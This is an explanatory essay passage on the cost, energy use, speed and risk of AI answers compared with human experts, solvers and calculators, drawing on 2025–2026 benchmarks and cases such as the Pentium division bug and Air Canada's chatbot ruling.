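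Software verification used to be too expensive for most programs, because people had to write the proofs. Proving that the core of one operating system, seL4, was correct took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. The proof checker rejects Claude's failed proofs, so they matter only for what they add to the cost.

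People still have to decide what to prove. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is a strong guarantee, but it doesn't cover larger inputs, or a program that runs without crashing and does the wrong thing. Choosing the right property to prove is again an open-ended task, though much smaller than reading all the code.

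Research on AI is a less clear case, because experiments produce scores but someone has to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate model wrote and ran the code. The best expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

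On average, a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 and a run by an expert cost $9,123, most of it salary. The true gap may be wider, because the expert standard was the best of about three attempts per task, and the other attempts also cost money. But the researchers had chosen tasks that were easy to score. On four of them, they repeated the test with two older models and withheld the scoring method. Efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the scores available. Still, both drops are in the direction one would expect if part of the models' advantage came from being able to check their work easily.

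### What the chain of thought costs

Most of what users pay for a reasoning model's answer goes toward the chain of thought, the text the model generates before the final answer. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, split the price of models' answers on seven benchmarks into the question, the chain of thought and the final answer. In the median case, the chain of thought accounted for 94.7% of the price.

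Whether extra tokens are worth the money depends on the task and on how much the model has already written. On competition mathematics problems, raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting increased accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and used a little over twice as many tokens. On a broad test of knowledge, the same change added 1.5 points and used about six times as many tokens. Writing more can help a model work out a proof, but it usually can't supply a fact the model never learned. On a programming test, the change used over three times as many tokens, and accuracy fell by half a point.

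By the formula for expected cost, an extra 1.5 points of accuracy is worth 0.015 × *L*. The higher effort is therefore worth at most 1.5 cents per question if a mistake costs $1, but $15 if it costs $1,000. This is presumably why Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Fable 5.2 already isn't justified for many tasks.

The last few correct answers are the most expensive. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science, deliberately leaving out questions that nearly every model could answer. GPT-5.5 got 86% right at medium effort for $28.20, or about 16 cents per correct answer. At its highest effort it got 90% right for $79.60, so the eight additional correct answers cost more than $6 each. GPT-5.4 cost about five cents a problem, the same as the model in our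 illustration, but it got 18% of the problems wrong.

More reasoning can even make answers worse. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, made small medical models write a minimum amount of reasoning. Without reference material, this raised the accuracy of a model with 27 billion weights from 58.1% to 80.1%. When the researchers supplied the relevant abstract from a medical journal, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points once the reasoning went beyond roughly 128 to 256 tokens. The abstract already contained the right answer, and the extra reasoning could lead the models away from it.

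Getting a model to resist irrelevant influences also costs money. With minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 accepted a default option almost every time, but with medium effort it did so less often than people. Cherep and colleagues estimate that low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort in this game, and medium effort about 100 times as much. The default was usually a decent choice, so the extra spending brought little benefit. It would be worth more to someone whose agent shops on websites with defaults designed to benefit the seller.

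The price of the same ability can also fall quickly. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of the original ARC grid puzzles at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. Chollet, who created the test, wrote that month that he could pay people about $5 per puzzle. A year later, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% for $11.64 each. The cost had fallen from about 900 times the human price to a little over twice as much. In the newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover how unfamiliar games work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation as saying that this model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Using moves more efficiently may not mean a lower cost, because a model could save moves by spending more on thinking between them.

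### Price, energy and time

The price of an answer is a poor guide to how much work the machine did. In tests by Du and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for about the same accuracy, but cost half as much. Wani and colleagues found that running open models on their own hardware cost between a half and a twenty-sixth of what cloud companies charged for the same work. They work for Lenovo, which sells such hardware, and their figures assume that the machines are always busy. A company that uses its servers for an hour a day would save much less, or lose money.

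Energy use depends more directly on how much a model writes. Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported in 2025 that the median text request to Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines but not training. That is 864 joules, which a human brain, running on roughly 20 watts, uses in 43 seconds. A pocket calculator may draw about 0.0002 watts, so ten seconds of use takes 0.002 joules, a hundred-thousandth of what the user's brain uses in that time.

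On these figures, a model uses less energy than a brain on a question that takes a person several minutes, and more on one that takes a few seconds. But the median request is short, and a chain of thought with tens of thousands of tokens would use far more. Nobody has published comparable figures for the most expensive models. Which side uses less energy also depends on what we count for the person. A brain uses nearly the same energy solving a problem as it does when idle, so the extra energy for a hard question is close to zero. But the person also needs energy for the rest of their body, a heated office and the journey to work.

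Electricity is also a tiny part of what users pay. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the median Gemini request uses less than a hundredth of a cent of electricity. The rest of the price has to cover chips, buildings, staff, research and profit.

Time can matter more than either. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach the top of a widely used index of models. He concludes that it suits work that can run overnight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that users can pay double to run the model two and a half times as fast. If the whole task sped up by that factor, they would wait 18 minutes instead of 45 and pay another $26.54. This is worthwhile if waiting costs them more than about $59 an hour, as it easily would for a team whose website is down but not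 for someone who is asleep while the task runs.

Newer models can be faster than older ones. On a test of using ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports that it also succeeded more often (72.6% against 65.7%). Both are much slower than a calculator. A correct answer can be useless if it arrives too late. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula contrast emergency triage, where staff may need a response within a second, with advice on a rare disease, where a minute's delay makes no difference.

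### Leaving the logic to a solver

A model doesn't have to carry out every step of a problem. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) compared large models that solve logic problems in words with small models that only translate them. The problems used deliberately false rules. For example, if every sparrow is a fish, every fish is made of wood, and Tweety is a sparrow, is Tweety made of wood? The problems required up to three steps and included irrelevant statements as distractions.

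The small models, with 10 to 14 billion weights, rewrote each problem as a list of facts, rules and one question. An ordinary program turned the list into code for Z3, a logic solver, which worked out the answer. In one version, Z3 checked the question and its opposite separately. Exactly one should be consistent with the facts and rules, so if Z3 gave the same result for both, the translation had to be wrong, and the model tried to repair it.

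The number of operations a model needs is roughly twice the number of weights it uses per token, multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion weights per token and needed 1,928 tokens per problem, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Phi-4, one of the small models, uses 14 billion weights and needed 1,281 tokens, or about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations. With Z3's help, Phi-4 got 99.7% of the problems right, compared with 94.3% for R1. McGinness and Baumgartner estimate that the small models with Z3 needed about 20% as much computation as R1. Nearly all of that went into translation, since the solver took only 1 to 10 milliseconds per problem.

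Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 also got nearly everything right without a solver, so compared with the best models of 2025, using a solver saved computing rather than improving accuracy. These are toy problems that fit a solver's language perfectly. A lease dispute doesn't come as a list of facts and rules, and most of the work would be deciding what the facts are.

The solver also shares the calculator's main weakness, which is that it can't tell when the problem was entered wrongly. If the model mistakenly writes that no fish is made of wood, Z3 will validly conclude that Tweety isn't made of wood. Running the opposite question won't catch the error, because the mistaken translation is consistent. The solver does prevent mistakes between the translation and the answer. Without it, the chance of such a mistake is small on a three-step problem but grows with every step, so the solver should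 help more on long problems.

### Losses that an average hides

Expected cost is an average, so two systems with the same expected cost can pose very different risks. Suppose one system makes a $100 mistake in 1% of its answers, while another makes a $1 million mistake once in a million answers. Both lose $1 per answer on average. A small firm can budget for the first kind of mistake, but a single mistake of the second kind would bankrupt it.

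Ordinary tests would make the second system look much better. In a test of 1,000 answers, the first would make about ten mistakes and the second would almost certainly make none. A common rule of thumb is that if a system gets through *n* trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Showing that severe mistakes happen less than once in a million answers would therefore take about three million answers without one. Most benchmarks have no more than several thousand questions, so they can't rule out rare severe mistakes by a model or a person.

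The number of people who rely on the same system also matters. Imagine that 10,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new tax form. About 100 will misread it, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. If they all follow one model with a 1% chance of misreading the form, the expected number of mistakes is still 100, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 10,000. The tax office could cope with 100 wrong returns every year far more easily than with 10,000 in a single year.

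Even exact arithmetic can fail in this way. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong, because a table built into it lacked five entries. For random numbers, about one division in nine billion was wrong. Most owners would never have noticed, but millions of computers had the same fault, and Intel put the cost of replacing the chips at $475 million. One advantage of a shared fault is that once someone has found it, a single correction can repair every copy, whereas thousands of clerks would all need retraining.

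Other people can exploit the shared behaviour of language models. In the game with the baskets, 12% of people turned down the default, but four of the models accepted it every time. A seller who discovered such a pattern could steer every customer who used one of those models. Each customer would lose only a little, perhaps too little for anyone to investigate.

### Who pays for a mistake

So far *L* has included the losses to everyone. Whoever chooses between a model and a person may count only the losses they bear themselves. In the first example, if a mistake costs $1,000, the total expected cost is $50.05 with the model and $40 with the person. But if customers bear the whole loss and can't claim it back, the company pays only $0.05 for the model or $20 for the person. It will choose the model, even though the total expected cost is higher.

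Courts can make the company bear the loss. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website falsely told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. Most customers wouldn't bring a case over a sum like that, so they will still bear much of the loss even where the law entitles them to compensation.

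Companies that sell chatbots also ask users to check the answers. Lefkowitz (2026), in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, quotes the small grey notices that say this under Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. He regards them as legal language that pushes responsibility onto the user, and wants products that help with the checking instead. ChatGPT's notice mentions only "important info", and he wonders how he is supposed to know what that is. By the formula, he is right that this is the hard part. Checking everything might cost more than the model saves, and users can check selectively only if they know which errors would be costly and which answers are doubtful.

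Professionals charge partly for accepting this responsibility. An accountant who signs a tax return can lose clients, a licence or a lawsuit, and usually carries insurance. A client who pays $20 for a human answer may therefore also be buying some protection if the answer is wrong. People who use models can provide the same protection by taking responsibility for the result. Cherep and colleagues used Claude and GPT-5 Codex for programming and editing, and state that they are entirely responsible for the final manuscript.

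Boghossian ties one kind of inference to responsibility, so he would see this as more than a way to allocate costs. But the law can hold a company responsible for a calculator, a guard dog or a chatbot without deciding whether any of them reasons, and it can excuse a person who plainly does reason.

### Does cost say anything about reasoning?

The formula has no term for how an answer was produced. It would give a model, a person and a solver the same expected cost if they had the same price, the same chance of an uncaught error and the same losses, even if they had nothing else in common. Neither a low price nor a high one can show that something reasons. A calculator is cheaper than any of the three, and in the logic problems R1 used about five times as much computing as the small models with Z3 but was less accurate.

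Cost can still rule out some explanations of a good result. Nobody could afford to run Block's lookup machine, for example, or a search through every possible proof. If a system solves a wide range of unfamiliar problems for a few dollars each, it must have some way of ignoring nearly all the wrong answers without trying them. We expect reasoning to do this, though good pattern matching could do it too.

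How a model reaches its answers also affects the chance of error when circumstances change. A bank that has watched a model handle 100,000 similar loan applications can estimate its error rate without knowing how it works. But if interest rules change, those cases may be a poor guide. A model that applies the rules it is given would probably adapt, while one that relies on what past applications had in common might fail on every application. Until the bank has new results to measure, it can only guess at the error rate, and how the model works is one of the few things it can base that guess on.
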